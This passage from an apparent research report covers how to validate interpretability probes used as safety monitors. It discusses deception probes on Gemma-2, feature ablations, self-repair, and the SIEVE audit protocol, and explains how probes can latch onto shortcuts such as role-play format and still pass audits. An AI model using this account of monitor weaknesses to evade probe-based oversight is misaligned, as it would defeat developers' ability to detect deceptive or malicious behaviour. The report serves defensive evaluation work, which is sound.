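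The experimenter blames variation within each class, such as differences in formality or length, which can tilt the difference of means towards a shortcut. Removing the largest such variation before fitting changed the Gemma-2 result from a 3-point rise to a 17-point fall. The proposed rule chooses between the two versions by comparing their cosine with a threshold of 0.80, but this threshold came from the same results it is used to explain.

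### The features that drive an answer

Tiwari and colleagues studied which parts of a truth probe's direction affect the behaviour of Gemma-2-9B. In their task, the prompt tells the model to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". They ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each aligns with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer is to each one. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists, though chance would give two or three.

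They then deleted sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer flipped.

| What they deleted | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1 |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8 |
| 16 random features | 0.7 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed its score about three times as much as the shared ones did, but had roughly half the effect on the model. Alignment doesn't measure how strongly a feature activates. When the researchers chose 16 features by both alignment and activation, 17.6 per cent of answers flipped, nearly as many as for the whole direction. So the probe contained information about which features matter, but its weights alone were a poor way to identify them.

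Whether these features represent truth is less certain. In one test on 800 statements, deleting shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and factual accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. Most flips were likely to be from "True" because the model had given that answer 710 times, but the rate was also higher, with 12 per cent of "True" answers flipping against 4 per cent of "False" ones. This pattern could reflect the loss of evidence for "True", as Tiwari and colleagues reasonably interpret it, but deleting a feature that merely made the model more inclined to say "True" would produce the same pattern.

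### Self-repair

An ablation can also have a small effect because the model's other components compensate for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer during factual recall, another layer increased its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds such compensation in many later layers of several models, though it is incomplete and varies a lot between components.

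*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for at least some of this apparent self-repair. Certain components always counteract a signal. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the model's preference for the right answer and one of these components subtracts 3 in response, leaving a net preference of 7. Deleting the neuron's signal also removes the subtraction, so the preference falls by 7 instead of 10, and the model appears to have repaired the other 3.

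To test this, the researchers varied the signal's strength instead of deleting it. They used true-or-false questions on four models, in which one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the preference for the right answer. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, as counterweights should, rather than switching on suddenly when it disappeared. Fifty-two of the 68 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it, but this ratio may not hold elsewhere because the researchers had picked candidate components by the words they promote or suppress.

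On this account, ablation correctly measures the net effect but understates the neuron's own contribution. This makes a null result hard to interpret when testing a probe, because strong compensation or a second copy could bring the net effect close to zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) suggests removing the main components first, then looking for weaker ones that have become important. A developer who deletes a probe's direction and sees no change could look for backups in the same way before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept.

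### Why an effect does not identify the concept

A clear effect is easier to trust than a null result, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. The toy probe from the start of the report has the direction (1, −3), where the first number in the activation stands for malicious purpose and the second for email format. Suppose the model refuses whenever the purpose number exceeds 0.5, regardless of format. Ablating the probe's direction changes a benign email's activation from (0, 3) to (0.9, 0.3), so the model now refuses it. The ablation has a clear effect on refusal, even though the probe's direction ranks malicious emails below harmless role-plays.

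The intervention works because the direction contains a little of the concept, and an activation with a large format value gets a large correction. Such mixed probes are probably common. In the image experiment by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, ordinary probes had an average cosine of 0.62 with deliberately misaligned probes, whose training images never contained the target object. Ablating an ordinary probe's direction therefore also removes 38 per cent (0.62²) of the squared length of the misaligned one. If the network's output then changes, either the object or its usual surroundings could be responsible.

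A model can also act on the shortcut itself. If safety training used many malicious role-plays, the model might refuse role-plays more readily, and steering along a direction that encodes only the role-play format would then increase refusals. A probe for purpose can be right even if steering along its direction has no effect on refusals, because a model can represent something without using it, as BERT does with the starts of phrases.

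To help test whether the direction measures purpose, a developer could ablate it separately on crossed prompts: malicious emails, malicious role-plays and their harmless counterparts. If the direction measures purpose and the model uses it to decide when to refuse, ablation should reduce refusals for both kinds of malicious prompt without changing behaviour that depends on format, such as the tone of a reply. In the toy model, the harmless email's new refusal would immediately reveal that the probe is faulty.

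### Combining the checks into an audit

Since each test has gaps, some researchers propose fixed sets of tests with rules for what a developer may claim afterwards. Li and colleagues would let a developer say that a probe distinguishes clean screens from a particular attack on a particular dataset. They would not let the developer say that it "detects malicious content" if a four-number baseline scores perfectly or if the probe can't be shown to separate the attack from gibberish. They added these checks after seeing the 0.998 result, and they call the protocol a candidate that others still need to test.

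SIEVE (Safety Indicator Evidence Validation Engine, 2026), from the experimenter who deleted the monitoring tag, also covers interventions. The probe must first beat chance by 0.03 and every text baseline by 0.02 on held-out data with at least 50 examples per class. SIEVE then gives separate verdicts on ablation and steering. Steering along the probe's direction counts as causally sufficient only if it changes behaviour more than steering along a random direction, a perpendicular direction or the same direction at the wrong layer, and if larger pushes have larger effects. If evidence is missing, the verdict is "insufficient protocol" rather than a fail. The deception probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got this verdict because it beat the text baseline but had no published intervention.

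Steering results often depend on other language models to judge the outputs, so the SIEVE audit requires two judges to agree. In the monitoring experiment, the judges gave the same verdict about 99 per cent of the time, nearly always that the behaviour was absent. Because their verdicts varied so little, Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was about zero. Steering had almost no behaviour to change, so its failure was weak evidence about the probe.

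To check that the audit did not simply fail everything, the experimenter also tested a direction that earlier research had shown to control refusal. On prompts in which harmful and harmless requests shared the same trigger words, this direction had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for the best text baseline. Ablating it cut the refusal rate from 79 to 47 per cent, while ablating a random direction changed it by 2 points. The direction still missed the top verdict for steering, because subtracting it changed the refusal rate by 18 points and subtracting a perpendicular direction changed it by 17. The rule may be too strict, or steering at that strength may disturb the model regardless of the direction used.

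A pass would mean that, for one model, layer and set of prompts, the probe predicts the label a little better than the text baselines and the model's behaviour depends on the probe's direction. SIEVE can't check how the developer chose the layer or the probe, so the score may be the best of many attempts. The required margin over the text baselines is also small enough that a probe scoring 0.99 would pass against a bag-of-words baseline scoring 0.96.

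A pass also would not rule out a shortcut that the model itself uses. Suppose a probe detects only role-play format in the model that refuses role-plays more readily. If every malicious prompt in the test is a role-play and no harmless one is, the probe will predict the label, and both ablation and steering will change refusals. The probe could also beat a bag of words by 0.02 if some role-plays are easier to recognise from context than from vocabulary. It could therefore pass every check in the audit, even though testing it on a few dozen harmless role-plays would show that it doesn't detect malice.
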